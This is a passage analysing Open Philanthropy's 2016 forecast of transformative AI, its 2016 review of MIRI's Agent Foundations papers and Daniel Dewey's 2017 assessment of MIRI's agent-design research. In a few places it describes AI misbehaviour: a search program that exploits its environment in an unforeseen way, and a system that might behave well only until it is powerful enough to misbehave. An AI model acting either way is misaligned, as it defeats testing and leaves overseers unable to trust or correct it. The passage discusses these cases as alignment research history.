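The feedback from researchers is a poor check on the 10 percent estimate. Open Philanthropy asked for comments on its plans and background views for the whole cause, often with little time. Karnofsky reported that he had discussed his high-level conclusions with many researchers in confidence and had seen few signs that they were "clearly unreasonable". A researcher who privately thought the chance was 2 percent might not call 10 percent clearly unreasonable, particularly in a friendly conversation about something else. Any figure they offered would also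 have been the kind of quick guess Karnofsky distrusted in surveys.

Ten of the 35 people approached did not take part. If all ten had opposed the forecast, 29 percent of those approached would have rejected it, even if all 25 who talked had accepted it. Probably far fewer did, since busy people turn down meetings for many reasons. But the staff most needed a good objection, and some of the likely sceptics were among those ten.

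### What a broader panel would have said

Muehlhauser had already suggested a better panel, a Delphi exercise in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and then revise their own. It would have combined people from FHI and MIRI with AI scientists who held very different views and had not made a career of the subject. Karnofsky liked the idea but feared that leading researchers would refuse, or that the exercise would take years. Surveys from the same period give some idea of what such a panel might have said, though most of the results came out after his forecast.

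The survey for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) opened three days before Karnofsky published. Three of the five researchers who ran it had positions at FHI, but the 352 respondents were authors from two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey defined HLMI more demandingly than Müller and Bostrom had, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. On average, respondents still gave it a 10 percent chance within nine years and a 50 percent chance within 45.

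Other respondents answered questions about particular jobs, and then about when machines would be able to do every job. Their average forecast reached 10 percent only after twenty years and 50 percent after 122. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports medians that are even further apart. Among respondents asked for a probability twenty years ahead, the median was 10 percent for HLMI but 0.01 percent for the automation of every job, a thousandfold difference due to wording. The two forecasts are inconsistent, since machines that can do every task can also do every job.

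In the same survey, Grace and colleagues found that neither seniority nor number of citations predicted when a researcher expected HLMI, which partly addresses the worry that Karnofsky's advisors were too junior. Forecasts did vary with where researchers had been undergraduates. Those from Asia gave HLMI an even chance within 30 years, and those from North America within 74. Consulting more senior experts would therefore probably have changed the forecast less than consulting experts from other countries.

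Walsh, a computer scientist in Sydney, expected specialists in ordinary AI and robotics to be more cautious than the people Müller and Bostrom had surveyed, many of whom came from a conference on artificial general intelligence. In early 2017 he surveyed 200 authors from AI conferences and 101 robotics experts, and both groups were more cautious. Their median dates for a 50 percent chance of HLMI were 2061 for the AI group and 2065 for the robotics group, more than twenty years later than in the older survey. But their dates for a 10 percent chance were 2035 and 2033, just inside Karnofsky's twenty years. These earlier dates are good support for his minimum because they came from a sceptical investigator and from people with no special interest in the question.

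A March 2016 survey by Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, can be reconciled with the forecast, though it seems at first to contradict it. Etzioni asked Fellows of the main American AI association when we will achieve superintelligence, and 80 answered. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none chose the next ten years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years and 25 percent chose never. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance within twenty years and an even chance within sixty would naturally choose "more than 25 years". Stuart Russell, who was worried about the risk, chose that answer. He and Allan Dafoe replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

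The Fellows' "never" answers are harder to reconcile with Karnofsky's claim. If a quarter of a panel puts the chance at zero, the others must average more than 13 percent for the whole panel to average 10 percent. But superintelligence is a much higher standard than transformative AI, so some of those Fellows might have accepted his claim.

A broader panel would probably have answered near 10 percent if asked directly, and far lower if asked about jobs. The first answer would have agreed with Karnofsky's number, but his description of it as moderately robust seems too generous, given how much the answers depended on the question.

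### The estimate in late 2026

The twenty years end in May 2036. AI has not yet brought a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution, but recent forecasts make the 10 percent estimate look low. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

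That is a forecast about ability, as are most forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that matches people at a wide range of intellectual work, whereas transformative AI is defined mainly by its consequences. A machine could match people at most tasks years before it changed the economy, and a less general one could transform the world by advancing a single science. An AI that can replace AI researchers comes close to meeting the scientific part of Karnofsky's detailed test, but the test also requires that it be able to develop a technology that goes on to drive a transition.

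Forecasts of AI's effects are more restrained. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) described a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. Its median member expected AI to rank as a "technology of the century" by 2040, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). That is probably a lower standard than matching the industrial revolution, and the date is four years after Karnofsky's. But *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little, and experienced general forecasters even less.

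If transformative AI arrives by 2036, the evidence will favour a forecast of 10 percent over one of 1 percent by ten to one, and a forecast of 50 percent over one of 10 percent by five to one. If it doesn't arrive, the evidence will favour 1 percent over 10 percent by only 1.1 to one. Because Karnofsky said "at least" 10 percent, his forecast also allows for any higher probability, so it could turn out to be right and still have been too low to plan by. He later gave nearly the same forecast on his blog, Cold Takes, where he put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 percent by 2036 and about 50 percent by 2060.

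Surveys of hundreds of strangers produced much the same minimum, so an early arrival would not show that consulting a few friends was a sound way to make the forecast. The advisors' distinctive contribution was their explanation of why deep learning might go so far. To judge that explanation, a reader would need the list of problems and the six estimates to see which obstacles turned out to matter and who had expected them to. Open Philanthropy made its later work easier to examine. Its *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* includes a 2021 report by Tom Davidson on whether AI could cause explosive economic growth. The report links to reviews by economists and to his exchanges with some of the sceptical ones.

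## The 2016 review of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

In 2016, Beckstead and Dewey investigated whether Open Philanthropy should fund MIRI, which Karnofsky had argued against funding four years earlier. Four technical advisors and eight outside academics read some of MIRI's recent mathematics, and most of them were unimpressed. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 anyway, a third of the yearly sum it had considered giving.

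### What Agent Foundations tried to solve

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) described three challenges for anyone who builds a machine more intelligent than people. The machine has to pursue its goals reliably, the goals have to be good, and the programmers have to be able to correct their mistakes. MIRI worked mostly on the first challenge because it offered the most problems that researchers could already tackle.

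Soares and Fallenstein thought testing a machine would not be enough. In one experiment, a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation of only the parts that seemed relevant would never have found this solution. A far more intelligent machine might find shortcuts that are harder to foresee and much more dangerous, so its builders would need to understand beforehand why it should behave well.

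MIRI used the history of computer chess to explain the kind of understanding it wanted. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, since no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how an ideal program could play by laying out every move and reply as a branching tree and working back from the endings. No computer can build the whole tree, but a programmer who knows about it can say what a practical shortcut is meant to approximate. MIRI wanted a similar ideal for reasoning in general.

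One missing piece was a theory of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things that already follow from what one knows. An outside reviewer of MIRI's work gave the example of the 10^100th decimal digit of π. Nobody knows this digit, so it seems reasonable to give the number 7 a probability of about one in ten. But the definition of π settles the matter, and standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows all the consequences of its beliefs. If *d* is the digit, the theory therefore allows only P(*d* = 7) = 0 or P(*d* = 7) = 1. MIRI wanted rules under which a reasoner with limited time could say

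P(*d* = 0) = P(*d* = 1) = … = P(*d* = 9) = 1/10

and then revise these figures sensibly as it calculated more. An AI that has to predict what a long program will do is in the same position, because it can read every line of the program without having time to run it.

Two MIRI papers each dealt with part of this problem. "Inductive Coherence" gave a method for respecting logical relationships, so that statements known to exclude one another never get probabilities that add up to more than 1. "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" gave a method for learning from patterns, such as 3 and 5 turning up about equally often among the known digits of π. The simplest methods for the two tasks conflicted.

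Another problem concerned a program that will install a new version of itself only if it can prove that the new version is safe. The program could try to argue that its successor's proofs are sound because its own are and both use the same logic. Kurt Gödel showed that a sufficiently powerful, consistent logical system cannot prove its own consistency, which blocks this argument. Benya Fallenstein of MIRI and Ramana Kumar found a partial workaround and implemented it in HOL, a logic used for computer-checked proofs. Each version can accept proofs from a successor that makes slightly weaker assumptions, so a program that starts with strong enough assumptions can approve a chain of successors of any chosen length.

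### How the review worked

MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher hired with a larger grant would contribute. This also helped avoid a possible conflict of interest, since Christiano might have worked with MIRI on older papers.

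Beckstead asked Nate Soares, MIRI's director, to predict the verdicts before the reviews began. The table's last column gives the probability Soares assigned to an outside reviewer's verdict being "good" rather than "meh" or "bad".

| Work | Subject | Advisors who reviewed it | Outside reviews | Soares's probability of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on HOL | Programs that reason about their own proofs | Two | One | 10 percent |
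| 2. "Optimal Predictors" (unfinished draft) | Logical uncertainty | Two | Two | 25 percent |
| 3. "Inductive Coherence" | Logical uncertainty | Two | Two | 20 percent |
| 4. "Asymptotic Convergence" | Logical uncertainty | Two | Two | 8 percent |
| 5. Logical induction (unpublished) | Logical uncertainty | Christiano, with Dewey from the staff | None | None given |

The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The HOL paper had only one outside review because Open Philanthropy struggled to find anyone with the right background. Logical induction had none because MIRI had not written it up and wanted to keep it confidential.

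The precaution about Christiano may have hurt MIRI. Soares had also listed a paper on game theory and gave it a more than 40 percent chance of being rated "good" by outsiders, higher than any of the others. Open Philanthropy did not include this paper, which built on an idea from an earlier one that Christiano had co-written.

*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) reproduces Beckstead's email to MIRI, which shows that the two groups of reviewers had different jobs. The academics were to judge the arguments, how new and difficult the results were, and what they added to the understanding of reasoning with limited time. Beckstead specifically did not want the academics to judge whether the work would reduce the risks of AI. The four advisors were to judge that, as well as how far the papers advanced MIRI's own agenda.

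Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and talked many times with MIRI's staff. At the end, he, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the advisors met for a day to compare impressions.

### What the reviewers found

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on Agent Foundations. It also concluded, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks compared with other research it might fund. It did not publish most of its argument for the second conclusion in 2016, but promised to publish its detailed reasons later.

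With the advisors' help, the staff estimated that the five results represented roughly what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would get considerably more done. The estimate covers only these five results, which MIRI had chosen partly to show what its newer staff could do. It would be a much harsher judgment if it covered everything the institute's several full-time researchers had produced.

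One of MIRI's donors, who knew Oxford's doctoral students in mathematics, thought the comparison unfair. He argued that turning a vague problem into a mathematical one can be most of the achievement, even if the theorems are then easy to prove. Steinhardt replied that he and other reviewers had cared about this too. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), which covers the three finished papers, supports his reply. An outside reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" found the general subject very interesting but saw no reason why a reasoner should have the particular properties the paper defined.

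The same reviewer had practical objections. The number of steps the paper's algorithm takes grows doubly exponentially, and an expression such as 2^(2^*n*) is already above 10^308 when *n* is 10. The algorithm's estimates eventually settle down, but someone who has to act before then cannot tell how close the estimates are to their final values.

An anonymous Open Philanthropy advisor questioned the connection with safety. The advisor argued that a system that misses a pattern can be safe if it estimates its uncertainty accurately, and that a system could satisfy the paper's definition while still being certain of something it has not proved, as long as it would correct the error with more computing time. As an example of better research, the advisor cited double Q-learning, a method that corrects a popular reinforcement learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how good its situation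 is.

"Asymptotic Convergence" received worse reviews. An outside reviewer thought any competent graduate student with enough mathematics could derive the main results in "a day or two". Another guessed it would take a junior professor or postdoctoral researcher a couple of weeks, and found several errors in the proofs that looked fixable. An advisor complained that the paper assumed away the real difficulty. Its method was sure to succeed only if it could already consult a predictor that made the best possible forecasts for both long and short computations.

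The reviewers made an exception for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, called the result an important milestone and thought the work deserved further support. Their main reservation was that nobody had yet tried the method on an actual program that updates itself. One advisor thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but still rated it less promising than the typical safety proposal. The other considered it about as promising as other safety proposals. Both expected advanced AI to rely mainly on evidence and rules of thumb, in which case obstacles to formal proof would matter much less.

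The advisors agreed most strongly that Agent Foundations was unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. Three of them had helped Karnofsky make a forecast whose lower end gave that scenario a one in ten chance. They agreed less about the rest. They generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial, but some thought it could be beneficial, though difficult. A funder might reasonably care more about the early scenario because it leaves the least time to prepare, but the case against the agenda is weaker for a funder who mostly expects transformative AI to come later.

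### MIRI's replies

MIRI had warned Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would not have time for the long conversations needed to see the point of the work. If this is right, a poor review is weak evidence that the work lacked value. Soares gave "Asymptotic Convergence" an 8 percent chance of a "good" from an outsider, so by his estimate a worse verdict had a 92 percent chance even if the work was valuable. Even if worthless work were certain to get a worse verdict, that verdict would be only about 1.09 times as likely for worthless work as for valuable work.

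But a group doing poor research could make the same prediction and be equally right. Open Philanthropy reported the warning and said it saw no compelling alternative beyond the long talks it was already having with MIRI and other safety researchers.

The predictions were only partly correct. Soares had given the HOL paper a 10 percent chance of an outsider rating it "good", but it got the warmest reception. He had also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. After one did, he conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications.

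Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had objected in advance to judging the work by its difficulty. He expected the ideas that eventually make AI safe to have a simple core, which reviewers would feel they could have thought of themselves. He thought MIRI's researchers were still confused where their proofs looked hard. This is a fair objection to asking how long a graduate student would need, but it does not address the advisors' doubts about whether the problems mattered.

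Soares agreed with nearly everything in the "day or two" review. He explained that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms, and that even an impractically slow method was progress because earlier ideals of reasoning could not be computed at all. He left improvements such as double Q-learning to machine-learning researchers, who were likely to make them without MIRI's help.

He traced most of his disagreement with the advisors to two beliefs. He was more pessimistic than they were about making very intelligent AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change what kind of advanced AI people build first. Reviews of individual papers could hardly settle whether he was right about either. MIRI's choice of problems makes sense if he was right about both. If the first advanced AI was going to be built with deep learning whatever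 MIRI did, MIRI's theory would have had to apply to deep learning to be useful, and the advisors saw little sign that it would.

MIRI acknowledged that the reviews were "generally negative" but defended the two papers on logical uncertainty because they had led directly to logical induction, a method for giving reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements. Logical induction combined the strengths of both papers, and MIRI thought it more significant than either, but no outside reviewer had seen it. The finished paper on logical induction contributed to a larger grant in 2017.

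In an online discussion that October, Soares said he was not surprised that his views were far from those of Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, because MIRI had not talked with them much about the reasoning behind its agenda. He was surprised at how little of that reasoning had got across to Dewey, who had worked with MIRI before and knew alignment research well from his time at FHI. Soares took much of the blame. About halfway through, Dewey had written up his understanding of MIRI's views, and the document contained many misunderstandings. Soares had also let the conversation focus on which specific failures each piece of research would prevent, although MIRI did not choose its problems that way.

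One participant in the discussion did not believe that such a gap could explain the result. Open Philanthropy had commissioned experts, Dewey had spent more than 100 hours on the review, and both he and Christiano had worked with MIRI before. The participant could hardly imagine a fairer evaluation, and thought it more likely that MIRI was working on the wrong problems or not doing much good research. He bet $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next evaluation would be no more favourable, and later conceded the bet.

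The two explanations are compatible. Dewey's notes are specific evidence that he and Soares had misunderstood each other. Steinhardt had warned Muehlhauser of a similar problem two years earlier, suggesting in a conversation that MIRI (2014) summarised that differences of culture and communication might be a bigger obstacle for MIRI with other researchers than the number of steps in its argument. But Soares also admitted that he had not fully clarified some of the ideas in his own mind, so Dewey may have had difficulty following MIRI's case partly because it was not yet clear.

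### Why the grant was $500,000

The larger option, about $1.5 million a year for two years, would have covered much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy rejected it mainly because of its doubts about Agent Foundations. It thought one could make a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the figure it felt would best signal its attitude. MIRI expected $1.6 million to $2 million from other sources in 2016, so the grant added 25 to 31 percent to that.

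Several of the reasons for giving anything at all had little to do with the papers:

- MIRI had written about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others did. The advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that this deserved some support.
- It had helped other researchers and organisations get started, and it might do more good of a kind that nobody could predict.
- It could increase the number and variety of people working on the risks, usually without drawing them away from places where they would do more good.
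- Its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy expected to ask for more.
- Open Philanthropy might have misjudged the research, which would struggle to attract conventional funding.

MIRI had announced a second agenda in May 2016, on making machine learning systems safe. There was too little work on it to review, but Open Philanthropy thought it might come to prefer this agenda. Apart from its concerns about the mathematics, Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of alignment, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being linked to MIRI.

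Open Philanthropy expected to give similar sums to fairly strong academic applicants, but stressed that it did not value MIRI's research alone as highly as theirs. It also listed MIRI's closeness to its own values, particularly those of effective altruism, as a point in favour, which helped MIRI even though the review had gone badly. An unknown group with the same five results, but without MIRI's history or shared values, would probably have received less.

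### How independent the judges were

Personal loyalty evidently did not stop Open Philanthropy's staff from criticising former colleagues at MIRI. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI, and Open Philanthropy regarded it as part of effective altruism. Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, worked for Open Philanthropy but took no part in the decision. Despite these ties, MIRI did not get the larger grant, and the staff published a blunt account of its weaknesses, with reviews that any later donor could read.

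A shared view of what good research looks like is harder to rule out. Open Philanthropy said that it and its advisors had an intuition that safety research works best when closely combined with the most advanced machine learning, and it counted MIRI's lack of hands-on experience in that field as a weakness. All four advisors worked in or near machine learning, and that summer they had published their own research agenda with two colleagues. They were judging a rival approach, and none of them worked mainly on the kind of mathematics that MIRI did, though their intuition may well have been sound.

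The published reviews show how this could affect the advice. When Open Philanthropy asked who might be better placed to solve the problem in "Asymptotic Convergence", an advisor listed papers by Christiano and Steinhardt, who were both Open Philanthropy advisors, and work by two other researchers. The advisor called this a very biased sample of the literature, which is natural, since people recommend what they know.

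At least two of them had been critical of MIRI for years before the review. According to MIRI's (2014) transcript of the 2013 meeting about its strategy, Karnofsky opened by saying that he often talked with Amodei and Steinhardt about how bad MIRI's decisions seemed to them. He added that he did not really know what MIRI was doing or why. A critic of MIRI's strategy could still judge its mathematics fairly.

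The four opinions were also not independent of one another. One advisor said they were sceptical of the HOL paper partly because they agreed with an essay by Christiano. Another, after talking with the other reviewers, added a passage that made the case for studying logical uncertainty somewhat stronger.

The outside academics' reviews support the finding that MIRI had made limited progress better than the finding that its agenda would do little to reduce AI risk. They found slow algorithms, weak motivation and gaps in proofs, and these criticisms do not depend on any opinion about AI risk. The second finding rests almost entirely on the advisors and Dewey, because Beckstead had not asked the academics about it. This was reasonable, because few academics had thought about the question. But specialists in software verification, for example, could have said whether such theoretical work had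 ever made complex systems safer.

Of the four advisors, Christiano had thought about these subjects the longest, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. By Karnofsky's rule for new topics, Christiano's opinion should have carried extra weight. Open Philanthropy gave it some, suggesting that he might understand the alignment problem more deeply and see better how MIRI could help. It treated this possibility as a reason to doubt its own conclusion and to give MIRI some money. However, Christiano had also worked with MIRI, which could have made him either more sympathetic or better informed. To tell which, Open Philanthropy would have needed someone who had studied the problem as long but had never worked with MIRI, and such a person would have been very hard to find in 2016.

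## Daniel Dewey's 2017 assessment and MIRI's larger grant

In 2016, Open Philanthropy said it had strong reservations about MIRI's research and hoped to write more about it. Dewey, who led its work on technical AI safety, did so in mid-2017 in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (Dewey, 2017). He thought that even mature work on highly reliable agent design had only about a 10 percent chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI, and that MIRI was already about the right size. That October, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, seven and a half times the 2016 grant.

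Dewey had shown a draft of the essay to colleagues, the technical advisors and MIRI. Some of their comments conflicted, and he thought it very likely that parts of the essay were mistaken, though he could not tell which. He published it without a long revision because people outside a small group had little chance to correct him through private comments. Soares, Christiano, Steinhardt and others, most of whom already knew the debate well, replied at length on the Effective Altruism Forum.

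### The case for HRAD

Dewey had often come away from talks with MIRI without a clear statement of why HRAD was necessary. He and his colleagues drafted several detailed arguments, but they did not find them persuasive or think they captured MIRI's views well. He fell back on a simpler case, which he and Karnofsky had put in their own words:

1. Advanced AI will have an enormous effect on the world, and with many plausible systems people will be unable to step in once the system is capable enough.
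2. Designers who have no satisfying description of how an AI should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to make the system catastrophically misaligned.
4. Designers without such a description will therefore probably cause a catastrophe, and the way to avoid one is to work out the description first.

Soares and Fallenstein had divided the work into four topics: realistic world-models (how a machine should learn about a world that contains the machine), decision theory, logical uncertainty, and "Vingean reflection" (how a machine can reason reliably about a more powerful one without simulating it).

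Dewey accepted the first premise and agreed that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. He also thought people should be very worried about an advanced AI unless they had a description of its workings that made them confident it was aligned. He saw the appeal of treating HRAD as basic science, since researchers such as Faraday and Turing had uncovered important truths that nobody could have predicted. But he doubted that HRAD would produce the description people needed.

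Soares thought the summary was decent but wanted to change the third premise. He worried about early design decisions that look small but later make the system extremely hard to align. In the early 1970s, for instance, the C programming language came to mark the end of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length, and programmers were still dealing with the resulting security holes decades later. Soares did not expect most serious flaws to end in catastrophe. He thought it more likely that the system would not work, or that its developers would easily see it was misaligned but not know how to fix it. This is more believable than Dewey's version, though it also makes proceeding without HRAD less automatically dangerous.

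### Formal ideals and working systems

Dewey expected HRAD to end in sets of axioms that completely describe some part of reasoning, so he looked for cases where such a description had helped with a real AI system. He found no case where someone had used one to predict, explain or fix a problem, or to design a system that avoided the problem. The closest example was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Two very accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but MIRI hoped for much more than that from HRAD.

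Dewey reasoned that if HRAD was going to help with advanced AI, some early results should already help with current AI, especially if the two were similar. He also suspected that practical approximations might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive, though he had gathered no evidence on this. He put the chance that HRAD would apply to early advanced systems at 25 percent, with a question mark after the figure.

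Soares replied that AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field was already using. He thought Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better examples of useful theory. Machine-learning researchers justify their methods with Bayes's rule, a formula for revising probabilities, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way. Another commenter suggested temporal logic, which engineers use to design software that runs several processes at once. Such software can freeze when two processes wait for each other. Temporal logic lets an engineer state exactly what should happen instead, for example that every process that requests a resource eventually gets it. The logic is useful even though it covers only one set of requirements and doesn't completely describe the program.

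Part of the disagreement came from uncertainty about what HRAD was supposed to achieve. Five years later, Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, still found the answer vague, and distinguished four arguments for the work:

- **Incidental utility:** the research is of some use for safety, whether or not it is the best research to do.
- **Deconfusion:** researchers need to become less confused about agents and reasoning before they can align AI, even if they never arrive at a precise theory.
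- **Precise specification:** researchers need a theory exact enough to build an aligned system from the ground up.
- **Prediction:** they need a theory exact enough to foresee roughly what any AI system will do.

Precise specification requires that people be able to understand and predict at least one advanced system well enough, while prediction requires that they be able to do so for all advanced systems, including those that somebody else builds by methods nobody understands.

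The lack of precedents Dewey pointed to is a strong objection to the arguments from precise specification and prediction. It is a much weaker objection to the argument from deconfusion, because deconfusion can succeed without a complete set of axioms, as the examples of Bayes and temporal logic suggest. But MIRI's supporters had used more than one of these arguments, and Dewey had reason to think MIRI wanted a full description.

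He also suggested that researchers test HRAD by trying to use it to understand how a program like AlphaGo might fail. AlphaGo has to act under logical uncertainty because it cannot calculate every continuation of a game of Go. He said he was most likely to become more optimistic through attempts to apply formal descriptions to real systems.

### What the lack of support showed

Dewey's next objection was that HRAD had fewer strong advocates among AI researchers than he would expect if it were very promising. He relied partly on the 2016 reviews and did not think poor communication could explain them. The reviewers had generally described the papers accurately, and Fallenstein and Kumar's paper had impressed some of them. AI researchers had also taken up other topics that MIRI had proposed, such as how to specify human values and how to make AI accept correction. This is a good argument, because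 MIRI's odd reputation should have put them off those topics too.

He called the technical advisors' assessment "probably the single biggest data point" on researchers' support. He had talked with them at length and was fairly sure that their views came from technical knowledge and research taste, but he was only moderately confident that this was true of the outside academics.

A commenter who worked on machine learning thought the wider field's silence meant very little, because most researchers had never come across the problems MIRI was working on. That is a fair criticism of judging the research by its number of advocates, but it does not apply to people who had read the papers.

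Dewey himself raised a more awkward counterexample, MIRI's decision theory, which deals with cases such as an agent whose choices others can predict. He was "pretty sure" that it was a very significant advance in philosophy, but few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication. His confidence came mostly from a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated the work. He accepted that AI researchers might be overlooking HRAD in the same way but thought it unlikely, because he knew of no comparable group of AI experts who had examined HRAD and vouched for it.

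Yet decision theory was one of HRAD's four topics. By Dewey's own account, then, a profession's lack of interest had been a misleading sign of the quality of part of the programme, although good philosophy may still not help in building safe AI. He judged both decision theory and HRAD by trusting a few people he considered well informed over the profession at large. He reached opposite conclusions because the philosophers he trusted liked the decision theory, while the advisors he trusted were sceptical of HRAD.

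### The alternative and where it came from

Dewey preferred an approach he called "learning to reason from humans", in which researchers train an AI to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people endorse. The system could also learn to recognise unfamiliar situations and check with people before acting. The approach suited machine learning at the time, and researchers would not have to foresee every critical problem and formally solve it beforehand.

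If safety did require HRAD, Dewey expected some informative failures to appear in earlier, less powerful systems. He admitted that these failures would not reveal every danger, since a system might behave well only until it was powerful enough to misbehave. One commenter thought HRAD would be more valuable if AI's abilities jumped suddenly, because developers might then get only one attempt. Dewey was more worried that trying to solve everything formally in advance would increase the risk, and he preferred to make systems that people could correct.

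Dewey put 75 percent, again with a question mark, beside the claim that other research looked more promising than HRAD. He based his view of the alternative heavily on the writing of Christiano, one of the four advisors whose scepticism had strongly influenced him, though he did not claim to represent Christiano's whole approach. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) had already pointed readers to an account of why its researchers and Christiano were pursuing different directions.

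The advisors' opinion of HRAD and the promise of the alternative are therefore not independent evidence. If Christiano was wrong about how people would build advanced AI, he could have misled Dewey about both. The advisors had also strongly agreed that HRAD was unlikely to apply to systems like those of 2017, so they influenced Dewey's view of its applicability too. Christiano was still well placed to criticise MIRI's approach because, as Steinhardt pointed out, he had started with it and moved towards machine learning over time. But Dewey's three objections gave his conclusion less independent support than their number suggests.

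Wei Dai, a cryptocurrency pioneer who had followed MIRI's work for years, commented that Christiano's approach might look better only because it was newer and had faced less criticism, with at most a tenth as much online discussion as MIRI's. Christiano answered that his work was easier to criticise because he was already writing code, and that MIRI would run into many of the same difficulties. Steinhardt and Dewey both found Christiano's reasons easier to understand than MIRI's, although he had written far less to justify them. Dai replied that a case may seem simple because nobody has yet forced its author to deal with the hard parts. As an example, he asked how an AI that uses only methods its overseer approves of would keep up with one whose owner does not care about safety.

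Steinhardt conceded that he was most sympathetic to the argument that Christiano's agenda fitted so well into ordinary machine-learning research that it might fail for reasons in many people's "collective blind spot". Dai then looked up the four technical advisors and found that each had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it. Steinhardt could not think of anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, so Dai named eight other people from an online forum on agent foundations. Three of them had since joined MIRI and would hardly have been neutral. Even so, consulting one or two of the eight could have shown whether the verdict on HRAD depended on the reviewer's training.

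### From 20 percent to 10 percent

Dewey gave four figures, which refer to different things:

| Figure | What Dewey was estimating |
|---|---|
| 25 percent (with a question mark) | HRAD will be applicable to early advanced AI |
| 75 percent (with a question mark) | Other research is more promising than HRAD |
| About 20 percent | Mature HRAD work would significantly help build aligned AI if researchers did relatively little other alignment work |
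| About 10 percent | Mature HRAD work would significantly help once other alignment research is taken into account |

Dewey put the chance that HRAD would help at 20% in a world with little other research, and at 10% if researchers had also pursued the alternatives. These estimates imply that if HRAD would help in the first case, there is a one-half chance it would still help in the second. Dewey explained why other research should lower his estimate, but not why it should halve it.

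The 75 percent does not provide the missing step. If it were the chance that other research leaves nothing for HRAD to do, the result would be 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, half of Dewey's figure. But research can be more promising than HRAD without making it unnecessary. The two chances are probably also connected, because much of Dewey's remaining hope for HRAD came from the possibility that advanced AI would look unlike current machine learning, in which case learning from humans might work less well. He also said that the optimism of MIRI's researchers, whom he respected, raised the lowest probability he was willing to give. Any of these could explain the higher figure, which looks more like an overall judgment than a calculation.

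The figures also suggest that Dewey lowered his estimate mostly because of the alternative research, for which he relied mainly on one advisor. Researchers' lack of interest could have lowered it by at most a fifth, from 25 to 20 percent, unless he had already allowed for it in the 25 percent.

The 10 percent figure applied only if HRAD reached a high level of maturity, so it was not the overall chance that money for MIRI would pay off. Dewey did not estimate how likely HRAD was to reach that level. If the chance were one in five, for example, the overall figure would be 2 percent.

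Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and AI risk, and HRAD attracted few such people. But other funders and researchers were likely to neglect HRAD, and MIRI could readily use more money. He wanted enough HRAD work to continue that people could find out whether he had underestimated it, but he was ambivalent about funding more.

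In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) accused Dewey of deferring to the taste of researchers who did not yet take the risk seriously. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before turning to agent foundations, thought that any reasonable version of hits-based giving would have funded MIRI generously. The accusation fits Dewey's point about attracting people to the field, but not his technical estimate, for which he gave most weight to advisors who he believed understood the importance of alignment. Ngo's argument about hits-based giving has some merit, though, since Karnofsky's own example of a grant worth making had a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing.

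### The grant of October 2017

The new grant was $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the 2016 grant but less than the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had turned down that year. Open Philanthropy now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget. It gave two main reasons for renewing and increasing its support sooner than expected.

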